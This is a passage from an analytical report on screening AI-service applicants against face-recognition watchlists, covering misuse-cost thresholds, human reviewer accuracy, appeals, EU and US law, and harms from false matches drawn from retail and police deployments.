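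Under the cost rule, a looser threshold can be worthwhile even when the chance of catastrophic misuse is tiny. Suppose a false flag costs $10 on average and the misuse would cause $10 billion of harm (both figures are invented). In the earlier example, the looser threshold avoids one miss for every 9,850 additional false flags, which cost $98,500. It is therefore worthwhile if refusing a listed applicant lowers the chance of the misuse by more than about one in 100,000.

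That reduction in risk is the product of several uncertain numbers. Suppose one listed applicant in 1,000 would attempt the attack, and one attempt in 10 would succeed with the model's help. Admitting a listed applicant then carries a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. If refusal would stop half of the successful attacks, it lowers the risk by one in 20,000, and the looser threshold prevents five times as much expected harm as it causes. If refusal would stop only one in 20, because the other attackers would use an open model or a resold account, it lowers the risk by one in 200,000, and the looser threshold prevents only half as much expected harm as it causes, even though the feared catastrophe is just as large.

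The right threshold depends just as much on the share of dangerous people on the list. A list of people with a record of trying to acquire pathogens might justify a low threshold. A sanctions list, or a list of politicians and their relatives, contains many people with no apparent interest in a biological attack, so the average miss does far less harm. Lowering the threshold also doesn't help catch dangerous people who aren't on the list.

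Without limits of this kind, anyone can use the argument to justify flagging half of all applicants, or all of them, by multiplying a small probability by a large enough harm. A provider that relies on the argument should publish its estimates of the probability, the harm and the effect of refusal, so that others can challenge them. It should also count any harm that false flags do to safety, for example by making real matches hard to find among thousands of wrong ones or by shutting out people who work on defences.

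A provider that fears catastrophic misuse has good reason to flag many applicants for a further check, but a much weaker reason to refuse them all. Suppose it let flagged applicants use the model for ordinary work, but withheld help with dangerous biology and hacking until someone had checked the match. If this cut the cost of a false flag from $10 to $1 and prevented the same harm, the looser threshold would pay for itself at a risk reduction of only one in a million. It would then be worthwhile even in the pessimistic case above.

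## Reviewing matches and hearing appeals

A provider that holds back a flagged applicant until someone has checked the match depends on that person to tell two similar strangers apart. People are much worse at matching unfamiliar faces than familiar ones, though most expect it to be easy because they seldom fail to recognise a friend. On standard tests, where guessing would score 50%, the average person often gets only 70 to 80% of pairs right, as Mueller, Hancock and colleagues note in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024).

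### How well people compare faces

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested a task close to watchlist review. Software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs for the eight faces most similar to each applicant's. In half of these lists of eight, the researchers replaced one face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that none of the faces matched.

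The 48 untrained participants got 47.6% of the candidate lists right, and 24 passport officers got 48.1%. The officers checked about 60 such lists a day in their jobs, but neither practice nor years of service seemed to help. Seven specialist facial examiners got 69.1% right. They missed the applicant about as often as everyone else did, but they were less likely to pick a stranger. The test was probably harder than reviewing a watchlist match, because two thirds of the applicants were aged 22 or under, and a reviewer at a gate usually has one candidate and more than 18 seconds.

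Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so a provider could gain a lot by testing people before hiring them as reviewers. On the same kind of test, *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) found that seven "super-recognisers", people with an unusual talent for faces, scored 76%, while examiners scored 69% and students 46%.

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested professionals under much better conditions. Participants rated 20 difficult pairs of photographs on a seven-point scale, from strong support for "different people" to strong support for "same person". Everyone except the students had three months and could use their own tools. The team measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a participant rates a random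 same-person pair above a random different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

| Group | Participants | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, who make faster and less rigorous comparisons | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Best of four algorithms, from 2017 | – | 0.96 |

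When a pair showed different people, the examiners gave the top "same person" rating in only 0.9% of judgements, or about four of 456. Even so, at least one examiner did worse than the median student.

Even in 2017, the best algorithm outscored the median examiner. But Phillips and colleagues found that averaging one examiner's ratings with that algorithm's scores gave a median AUC of 1, better than two examiners together. A skilled reviewer who judges independently can therefore improve on the software's accuracy. The gain may be smaller at a watchlist gate, because the software has already given a high score to every pair that reaches the reviewer.

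### Why flagged pairs are the hardest to judge

The software compares each applicant with 10,000 listed people and, if it flags her, shows the reviewer the one who looks most like her. Falsely matched pairs therefore look more alike than random pairs of strangers. At a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1%, the reviewer sees roughly the 1% of unlisted applicants who most resemble someone on the list. At 0.01%, the reviewer sees one in 10,000, and the resemblance is closer still. A stricter threshold therefore produces fewer false flags, but reviewers will probably get a larger share of them wrong.

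White and colleagues concluded from their results that strangers picked by software from a huge database are easier to mistake for the applicant than strangers picked by researchers from a small one. Ageing made the applicant hard to find in lists that included an old photograph, but it can't explain the many errors on lists that didn't. Mueller and colleagues add that people and software tend to make mistakes on the same pairs, so a reviewer is least reliable where the software has already failed.

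The make-up of the gallery can affect reviewers as well as software. People usually find it harder to compare faces from ethnic groups other than their own, but White and colleagues found more wrong identifications for white applicants. They suggest that the software had more white lookalikes to choose from, since about three quarters of Australian passport holders are white. If they are right, an applicant who shares a nationality with most people on a watchlist is more likely to be flagged, and the reviewer will have a closer lookalike to rule out.

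### How the software's verdict influences reviewers

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers to judge whether 12 difficult pairs of faces showed the same person. Some volunteers also saw a label reading "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or another person. The team assigned the labels regardless of whether they were correct. Without a label, volunteers mistook 19% of the different-person pairs for the same person. The rate was 17% when the label read "different people" and 25% when it read "same person".

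The labels changed how much similarity volunteers required before answering "same", but didn't make them any worse at seeing differences between faces. Labels from a person had the same effect as labels from a computer, so a second reviewer who knows the first one's decision is not giving an independent opinion. Every case in a watchlist review arrives with the label "match", so 25% is the most relevant of the three rates.

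Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 people judge each pair of faces alone, then again after seeing the verdict of a system that was correct 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's own. They overruled some of its correct verdicts, and some people abandoned a correct answer to agree with it when it was wrong. However, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, identified a skilled subgroup who outperformed the software when they worked with it.

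Unlike in these experiments, true matches are rare among the flags at a watchlist gate. In the scenario with a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, only about one flag in 1,000 is right, and reviewers would soon notice. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants missed nearly half of the different-person pairs when these made up 10% of the test, but only a quarter when they made up half. Because people miss more of whichever kind of pair is rare, reviewers at a gate would wrongly match fewer unlisted applicants but let more listed people through.

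Information about the listed person can also influence a reviewer. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 people a photograph of a criminal and three supposed matches, who were all presumably innocent. In one task, each candidate had a random similarity score. Participants rated the candidate with the highest score as the most similar, but did not pick him more often. In another task, each candidate had a random piece of biography, and 57% of participants picked someone. Just over half of those who did chose the man with a record of similar crimes, compared with the third expected by chance. A watchlist entry is similar information, because it shows that the candidate has been sanctioned or banned.

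Stewart and Kukucka recommend that reviewers record a decision before they see any score or background, and that a colleague who doesn't know the first decision repeats the comparison. Mueller and colleagues found that a bare "match" or "mismatch" pushed participants towards "match" and made them overconfident on difficult pairs, while a numerical score did not. A provider that reveals the software's result after the reviewer decides should therefore show the score. The evidence on screen layout is less settled. Stewart and Kukucka suggest showing candidates one at a time, but Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, found fewer false identifications when people saw several at once. Their 180 participants had to memorise the face first, whereas someone reviewing an access check does not.

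Poor photographs make reviewers more dependent on the software. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan and colleagues, 2022), masks made reviewers less accurate and more likely to follow the algorithm, but no less confident. A reviewer who receives a dark or blurred selfie should ask for another instead of guessing.

### What names, birth dates and document numbers add

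A reviewer can compare facts unrelated to the face, such as birth dates. Suppose the software falsely matches applicants to listed people within a 20-year range of ages, with birth dates spread evenly. An applicant would have about a one in 7,300 chance of sharing the listed person's exact birth date. Of 99,500 false flags, only about 14 would remain after this comparison, which a computer can do at almost no cost. No group in the face-matching studies came close to clearing that large a share of false matches.

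Comparing the applicant's details with the listed person's works only if the listed person applies under his real identity. Someone who uses another name will also have a different birth date, so if the reviewer clears everyone whose details differ, the face search will catch almost nobody whom name screening would have missed. The reviewer therefore has to establish that the identity document is genuine before relying on its details.

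Each fact also has its own weaknesses:

- Names vary in spelling when people write them in another alphabet, and many people share the common ones.
- Sanctions lists sometimes give only a year of birth or several possible dates. Some countries record January 1 for people whose birthday nobody knows, so an exact match on that date means little.
- A matching document number is strong evidence that the applicant is the listed person or is using his passport. A different number proves little, because people renew passports and some hold two.
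- Twins share a birth date, a nationality and usually a surname, so a reviewer needs their first names or document numbers to separate them.

If banned users signed up with false details, a provider's own list of them may contain nothing reliable except their faces. An applicant who resembles one of them can't clear herself by showing that she has a different name. She would need evidence of her history, such as confirmation from an employer or an account that she was using before the ban.

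### Workload and the wrongful refusals that remain

At five minutes a case, reviewing 1,000 false flags a month takes about 83 hours, a little over half of one person's working time. Reviewing the 99,500 false flags in the base case takes about 8,300 hours, which would require about 60 full-time reviewers. The 6,400 cases between the two thresholds in the previous section's example would require about four reviewers.

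A provider could cut the base case to six reviewers by allowing 30 seconds a case, but the reviewers would probably be less accurate. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, cite several studies in which people got worse at spotting that two faces differed when they had to hurry, or as a long session went on. Almost every pair the reviewers would see shows two different people. A safer way to reduce their workload is to record which pairs a reviewer has cleared, so that an applicant doesn't return to the queue each time the software finds the same lookalike.

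The table estimates how many unlisted applicants a provider would still refuse if reviewers looked only at faces. The middle row uses White, Kemp and colleagues' *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), in which officers comparing photographs with the person in front of them accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" ones.

| Reviewers | False matches they accept | Wrongful refusals from 1,000 false flags | Wrongful refusals from 99,500 false flags |
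|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained volunteers who see the label "same person" | 25% | 250 | 24,900 |
| Passport officers | 14% | 140 | 13,900 |
| Facial examiners, counting only their most confident ratings | 0.9% | 9 | 900 |

Most providers could not achieve the result in the last row, because those examiners had three months for 20 pairs. Refusing access only when examiners give the top rating would also clear some true matches that they were less sure about. The figures in the first two rows may be too low, since flagged pairs are unusually similar, or too high if reviewers get used to clearing people.

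Reviewers also wrongly clear some listed applicants. Volunteers in Howard and colleagues' study accepted 72% of true matches when the pairs were labelled "same person". At that rate, reviewers would confirm about 68 of the 95 listed applicants whom the software caught. With 1,000 false flags, the provider would refuse 68 listed people and 250 unlisted ones, so nearly four in five refusals would still be wrong. Review of this quality raises the odds that a match is correct only about threefold.

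Requiring two reviewers to agree would reduce wrongful refusals. If their errors were independent, both would accept about 6% of false matches, and wrongful refusals would fall from 250 to 62. The real number would be somewhere between the two, because a close resemblance can fool both reviewers. The second reviewer needs to see only the cases that the first confirmed, which adds about a quarter to the workload. Requiring agreement would also miss more listed people, with as few as 49 of the 95 still refused.

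### What a usable appeal needs

Any affordable review will leave some wrongful refusals in place, so applicants need a way to appeal. The provider must tell an applicant that it has refused her and give a reason specific enough to answer. If she is told only "We could not verify you", she can't know whether to retake a photograph or prove that she isn't someone else. A different reviewer should decide the appeal by a fixed date, without seeing the first decision. The appeal must also rely on more than a repeat of the same face search, which would find the same resemblance.

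Giving applicants a reason could warn the people a provider wants to keep out. Attackers on a private ban list, for example, could learn that a new name is not enough. The risk is small with a public sanctions list, since anyone can look up who is on it. In either case, the provider can tell an applicant that her face resembled a listed person's, without revealing whose, and ask for specific evidence.

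OpenAI and Anthropic publish parts of such a process. The table covers OpenAI's help page on age prediction and Anthropic's on identity verification.

| Requirement | OpenAI's age checks | Anthropic's verification and bans |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An email and a prompt when an account moves to the teen version | Prompts for verification, but no description of how users learn of a ban |
| A specific reason | The user may be under 18 | A general list of possible causes |
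| A different reviewer | Not mentioned | The Safeguards team investigates, with no promise of a new reviewer |
| A time limit for the decision | None given | None given |
| A route without the same face match | A government ID, if the user can't take a selfie | New photographs or another ID, then a help form |

OpenAI comes closest to offering an alternative to face matching, although in Italy Persona may ask for both a selfie and an ID. OpenAI users can also send objections about age prediction to a privacy address. Anthropic provides a separate appeal form for bans. Both companies' pages deal mainly with problems that a better photograph or document can fix, and neither describes how to appeal a watchlist match.

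Persona is not the obvious place to appeal, because its terms, as quoted in the OpenAI forum post *We need to talk about org verification*, describe it as a service provider acting for its customer. Anthropic likewise says that it sets the rules for how its users' verification data is used and kept.

Deleting photographs quickly protects privacy but can make an appeal harder. OpenAI says Persona deletes the ID and selfie within seven days of an age check, after which nobody can re-examine the comparison. Anthropic can view the records on Persona's platform when it reviews an appeal. The forum post quotes terms under which Persona could keep face scans for up to three years, far longer than an appeal should need. A provider could instead set a short appeal period and keep the images only until that period ends or the appeal is decided.

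### What EU law requires

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely unless an exception applies. An AI provider would most likely rely on the applicant's explicit consent, which must be freely given. A commenter on the forum post, who is not a lawyer, argues that consent isn't free if applicants can only get access by submitting to a face scan. In judging whether consent is free, the GDPR does count it against a company if it makes a service conditional on consent to processing that the service doesn't need.

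A face watchlist also contains biometric data. The people on it are unlikely to have consented, so the provider needs an exception other than consent. One exception covers processing for a substantial public interest, but only on the basis of EU or national law.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and legal authorisation. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions that use biometric data are allowed only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The providers' pages don't state a time limit, but another article generally gives the company one month to respond to a request under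 these rights.

It is unclear whether losing access to an AI system is significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The case is stronger for a developer whose income depends on the system than for an occasional user. A provider can't avoid the article by having someone approve every match without real scrutiny. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could plausibly apply to a vendor's face match. The European Commission proposed changes to both articles in November 2025, so a provider should check the current wording.

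The EU's AI Act classifies remote biometric identification as high-risk. It defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. An applicant who takes a selfie for an identity check is actively involved, so a search of that selfie is probably not "remote". That argument is weaker if the provider doesn't tell her about the search, or later compares her stored selfie with new watchlist faces. The Act exempts biometric verification, but only for systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who she claims to be, so the exemption doesn't resolve whether the search is high-risk.

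The classification matters because the Act generally forbids anyone to act on a match from a high-risk remote identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The experiments support a similar safeguard. If a selfie search falls outside the definition, the Act does not require the provider to obtain this confirmation.

Those rules are not yet in force. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted amendments that mainly gave the EU more time, Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Mills reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) that the main deadline for this class of high-risk systems is now December 2, 2027, 16 months later than before, and that the human oversight duties are unchanged. In *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), European Parliament Research expects the whole Act to take effect in 2028.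 Since February 2025, however, the Act has banned the use of AI to create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras, and this ban applies to anyone building a gallery.

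## Estimating the harm of wrongful refusals

The number of people whom a provider wrongly refuses doesn't show how much they lose, since one might miss a weekend's entertainment and another might lose her customers. A rough estimate multiplies four numbers:

harm = false flags × share upheld after review × days without access × loss per day

The first two give the number of wrongful refusals, and the other two give the average harm from each. Reports to the authorities and the storage of face data need a separate count, because the harm they cause doesn't depend on how long someone is without access.

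### A low case and a high case

Both cases use the scenario's 10 million applicants a month and 10,000 listed faces.

| Factor | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flags a month | 1,000 | 99,500 | False match rate of one in 100 million, or one in a million |
| Share upheld after review | 14% | 25% | Error rates of passport officers, or of volunteers told that the faces match |
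| Wrongful refusals a month | 140 | 24,900 | The two rows above, multiplied |
| Days without access | 7 | 90 | Invented |
| Average loss per day | $1 | $15.40 | Invented |
| Harm a month | $980 | $34.5 million | |

In the low case, everyone refused is a casual user who values a day's access at $1, a little more than the daily price of a $20 monthly subscription. In the high case, 90% are casual users, 9% use the system for work and lose $50 a day, and 1% run a business on it and lose $1,000 a day. The business users account for about two thirds of the total loss.

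The high estimate is about 35,000 times the low one. The number of false flags accounts for a factor of 100, the time without access for 13, the loss per day for 15, and the quality of review for less than two. A provider would therefore reduce harm most by lowering the number of false flags, and next by deciding appeals quickly. Cutting the wait from 90 days to seven would lower the high estimate to $2.7 million.

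The formula also leaves out people whom a reviewer clears, who still lose something if the provider blocks them during the review. With a two-day wait, they would together lose about $1,700 a month in the low case, more than the people the provider wrongly refuses, and $2.3 million a month in the high case.

With these delays included, a false flag costs an average of $2.70 in the low case and $370 in the high case. The earlier calculation about catastrophic misuse assumed $10, which meant that refusing a listed applicant had to lower the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by about one in 100,000 to justify the looser threshold. At $370, it would have to lower that chance by about one in 2,700.

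### What a refused person loses

Each day, a wrongly refused user loses the difference in value between the service she wanted and the next best one she can get. A casual user can often switch to another chatbot in a few minutes, but an employee may be unable to switch because her employer has approved only one system or because her colleagues' work is stored in the one that refused her.

A business that builds on a provider's API can lose much more. It has written and tested its software for that provider's models, so switching takes time, and its customers may be without a service until it is done. Those customers never applied to the AI provider, so the formula leaves out their losses unless the loss per day includes them.

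Some refusals cover only the strongest models. A developer who fails OpenAI's organisation check can still use the models that don't require it, so she loses only the advantage of the stronger ones. This loss may be small for routine work but large for a security researcher trying to find a flaw before an attacker does.

The evidence of actual lockouts is anecdotal. It includes the OpenAI forum user whom the company turned down after he passed Persona's check, and the people who told Meduza that Anthropic had banned them after they uploaded Russian passports. None of these cases shows a false match with a face on a watchlist. Complaints can't be used to estimate a rate either, since most refused people probably never post about it and some who do may have broken the provider's rules. The 90 days and the $15.40 therefore remain guesses. A provider could replace the first guess by recording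 how long each overturned refusal lasted, and the second by asking the people affected.

### Shops

The best documented harm from a commercial face watchlist occurred at Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Rite Aid's system produced thousands of false matches in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. After an alert, employees followed customers around, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. Some customers left without their medicines, according to the FTC's blog post on the complaint. The Record reports that a false match led to the search of an 11-year-old girl, whose mother missed work to comfort her. The software also matched a Black woman to someone an employee described as "a white lady with blonde hair", according to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*.

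The FTC said Black, Asian, Latino and women customers were especially likely to suffer these errors. It blamed the way Rite Aid ran the system as well as the software. Managers told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", so the list grew to tens of thousands of people, many of them shown in blurry camera stills or phone pictures. Rite Aid didn't ask its first vendor whether anyone had tested the software, and it didn't track false matches.

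A single stored image can cause a lot of harm. At Rite Aid, one image set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Another, which staff in the Bronx had uploaded, produced over 1,000 alerts in a few months, 99% of them around Los Angeles. That image accounted for nearly 5% of all Rite Aid's alerts in that period.

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the photographs and any algorithms developed from them. If it uses another biometric security system, it must tell people when it enrols them or acts against them, and answer their complaints in writing. Rite Aid said that it had used the technology in a small group of stores and had stopped before the FTC began investigating. Because the case settled, no court tested the allegations.

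An AI provider could easily compile its list badly and fail to track errors, as Rite Aid did. Rite Aid's error rates don't apply to AI providers, though, since an applicant usually takes a clearer picture than a shop camera and can show a passport. She also isn't humiliated in front of her family. But she may not know why she has lost access, whereas a shopper knows that someone has thrown her out and can often buy the same medicine at another shop.

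British shops have had similar cases. Many use Facewatch, which runs a watchlist service for retailers. A woman calling herself Sara told the BBC in 2024 that staff at a Home Bargains store had accused her of theft, searched her bag and led her out, and that she was then banned from every shop using the system. Facewatch acknowledged the error. In 2025, two Home Bargains shops in Greater Manchester ejected Danielle Horan over toilet paper she had paid for. The software had recognised her correctly, but she should never have been on the watchlist. A stricter match threshold doesn't fix that kind of mistake, which an AI provider could also make when adding someone to its list of banned users. These are individual cases, and there seem to be no public figures for calculating the shops' error rate.

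### Police cameras

Police forces publish much better figures. In live face recognition, software compares passers-by with a watchlist. When it finds a possible match, it alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Faces per false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 300,000 |
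| London, January 6 to September 7, 2026 | 4.07 million | 2,435 | 13 | 313,000 |
| Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | Not given | 1 | 470,000 |
| Western Australia, five months of 2026 | 1.38 million | Not given | 9 | 153,000 |
| London railway stations, 2026 | Over 500,000 | Not given | 1 | 500,000 |

In the first row, the number of alerts comes from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, and the number of faces comes from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts from over three million faces for the calendar year 2025. The second row adds up 248 deployments in the force's log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026*. It leaves out about 40 alerts that the force lists as true but unconfirmed. If all of those were wrong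 too, London would have had about 50 false alerts in 2026. The Croydon pilot, which used fixed cameras, probably overlaps with the London rows.

London's watchlists in 2026 mostly held between 17,000 and 18,700 faces. If false alerts are proportional to the length of the list, the same rate would give the AI provider in the scenario about 18 false flags a month. With reviewers as good as passport officers, two or three people a month would wrongly lose access. The low case may therefore be too pessimistic for a provider with excellent software, a strict threshold and photographs as good as the police's. The comparison is imperfect because the same person can walk past a camera several times. Nobody knows how many listed people the cameras missed, either, so the low false alert rate may come with many misses.

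About 0.5% of London's alerts were false, a far smaller share than at most of the gates described earlier, partly because police choose places where wanted people are likely to be. In 2026, about one face in 1,700 set off an alert that the force counts as true, whereas only one applicant in 100,000 in the scenario is on the list. With 95 correct flags and 18 false ones, about one flag in six would be wrong.

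Two London trials of live facial recognition had almost the same rate of false alerts but led to very different numbers of arrests. In Croydon, police made 173 arrests with one false alert, according to *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026). The British Transport Police's cameras at railway stations led directly to no arrests, according to Liang (2026) in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. In June 2026, after 330,000 scans, the rail trial's only alert had been false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology.

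Police prefer to divide false alerts by all the faces scanned, which gives very small percentages. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says Western Australia's force put its error rate at 0.00065% and Civil Liberties Australia disputes the calculation. That percentage is a fair measure of a passer-by's risk of a false alert, but not of the share of alerts that were wrong. That share was about 3% if the force's 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks each came from a separate alert.

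The errors were also unevenly spread. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of London's 10 false alerts in 2024–25 involved Black people. The Metropolitan Police said the imbalance wasn't statistically significant. Ten cases is a small sample, but even if half of the people scanned had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more such alerts out of 10 only about 5% of the time. Black people make up about 13.5% of London's population, though probably more in some of the places where police used the cameras. The imbalance could come from the make-up of the watchlist instead of the algorithm, but the harm to the person stopped is the same either way.

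The speed of correction in policing carries over least to AI access, because an AI provider has nobody with the applicant to check the match in person. Officers didn't stop four of the 10 people, and spoke to the other six for under five minutes. Police stops aren't always so brief, however. In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints, according to Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. He later received a settlement, although the court upheld the force's revised policy.

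### Reports to the authorities and stored faces

Police have made wrongful arrests after investigative face searches. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames officers for treating the results as grounds for arrest instead of leads to investigate. An AI provider could contribute to a wrongful arrest by passing a false match to police.

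The number of such reports matters more than their average harm, because most come to nothing but one could ruin a life. If the provider reported 1% of the wrongful refusals in the high case, it would name about 250 innocent people a month. Persona denies sending OpenAI users' data to financial crime agencies. But American companies must report to OFAC within 10 business days any property they block under sanctions, so acting on a false sanctions match can create a government record.

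Storing face data creates a risk for everyone who applies, including people the provider admits. In the scenario, a provider that deletes selfies after seven days would hold about 2.3 million at any time, while one that keeps them for three years would hold 360 million. A breach in the second case would expose about 150 times as many pictures, and people can't change their faces as they would a password. The Metropolitan Police, by contrast, say they immediately delete the biometric data of passers-by who don't match.

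### When every provider refuses the same person

Switching providers limits the harm of a wrongful refusal only if another provider accepts the applicant. Suppose the same 10 million people apply to five providers, and each provider wrongly flags one unlisted applicant in 10,000, or about 1,000 people. If the providers' errors are independent, almost everyone flagged by one can use the other four. If all five use the same software, threshold and watchlist, roughly the same 1,000 people lose access to all five. Each provider's error rate is the same in both cases, so testing each one separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

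Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this "outcome homogenization", meaning the extent to which the same people or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker. They tested whether it grows when decision-makers share components such as training data or models. On standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably increased it, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. Sharing foundation models, which developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how they adapted them.

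These experiments didn't test watchlist searches, but they suggest that different vendors may make the same mistakes if they trained their software on the same faces. They also suggest that a provider that has equalised its error rates between groups may still refuse the same individuals as its competitors. Even unrelated algorithms may confuse siblings who look alike. Asking the applicant for a fact that doesn't depend on her face is therefore a stronger safeguard than sending her picture to a second vendor.

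Research on hiring and lending raises the same worry. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) notes that applicants could be locked out of a market if every firm uses one algorithm. It also shows that firms can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives. This result is less relevant here because employers compete for a limited number of candidates, while one AI provider's decision to admit a user doesn't stop another from admitting her.

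In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that one firm's arbitrary decision is not necessarily a moral problem, but that applying the same arbitrary rule across a whole sector can be, because it shuts people out of a broad range of opportunities without good reason. They suggest adding some randomness so that the same people aren't always rejected. Randomness suits hiring better than a watchlist. A provider that randomly ignored some matches would let in listed people as well as those matched by mistake, and the main reason to share a list is to refuse dangerous people everywhere.

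A better remedy is to share corrections as widely as matches. If one provider establishes that an applicant is not the listed person, the vendor could clear that match for all its customers. The vendor would have to keep some record of her to do this, which conflicts with deleting her data quickly, so she should be able to choose whether it keeps one.

There is no evidence that AI providers share a face watchlist. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, but Persona's chief executive says that OpenAI's watchlist service runs separately. Name screening is more likely than face screening to produce correlated errors, because different companies use the same public sanctions lists. Someone who shares a name and birth date with a sanctioned person may have trouble with all of these companies, and applying again won't help unless a reviewer looks at new information.

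### Liability in the United States

American law gives a refused applicant no general right to an accurate face match. The FTC can act against a business practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. In the Rite Aid case, the FTC treated the company's failure to test and monitor its system and to allow for unequal error rates as part of an unfair practice, without alleging that Rite Aid meant to discriminate. A refused applicant can complain to the FTC but can't sue under the FTC Act.

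A person wrongly refused by a face screen may be able to sue under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before scanning someone's face geometry, a company must give written notice and obtain a written release, which may be electronic. It must also publish a retention policy and destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if greater. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people can sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method.

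The Illinois law doesn't regulate accuracy, so an applicant who signed a valid release can't sue under it just because the software confused her with someone else. An applicant who never signed one might have a claim even if she was admitted. If a provider scanned 100,000 people in Illinois without valid releases, it could owe $100 million even if it had never wrongly refused anyone. The gallery adds to the risk, because people on a watchlist are unlikely to have signed releases.

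The Fair Credit Reporting Act deals with accuracy and has already produced a case about false watchlist matches. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had marked people as possible matches to the Treasury's sanctions list by comparing only first and last names. A car dealer refused to sell to one of them, Sergio Ramirez, who sued on behalf of 8,185 people. In 2021, the US Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses had suffered a concrete enough harm to claim damages over the inaccurate alerts. By that reasoning, an applicant who lost access would have a much stronger case than one whom a reviewer cleared before any refusal. The applicant who lost access would still have to show that the vendor's match counts as a consumer report, and a vendor that only processes data on a provider's behalf would probably dispute that.

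Discrimination claims face a different obstacle, which is proving intent. Section 1981, a federal law dating from 1866, bans racial discrimination in making contracts, which could include opening an account. The plaintiff must show that the company discriminated intentionally and that she would have got the contract but for her race. A higher false positive rate for her group would rarely be enough by itself, even if the provider knew about it. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers online businesses and more kinds of discrimination, but it too usually requires intent. A rule against Russian passports would be deliberate, but section 1981 covers discrimination based on race or ancestry, not country of origin alone.

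## Comparing face watchlists with other access controls

A provider that wants fewer wrongful refusals can also replace the face search with another access control. It might screen names, check each selfie against the applicant's own passport, vet only the people who want dangerous capabilities, monitor how people use their accounts, or accept a digital credential. For each method, an assessor needs to know how many people it wrongly refuses, how many listed people it misses, which groups its errors affect, what data it collects and what kind of misuse it can stop. Providers have published very little of this information, so some of the best figures come from banks, airports and government websites.

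### Screening names and birth dates

Most false hits in name screening happen because people share names. TransUnion's sanctions alerts, for example, compared only first and last names. Thousands of law-abiding Americans share a first and last name with someone on the Treasury's list, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*.

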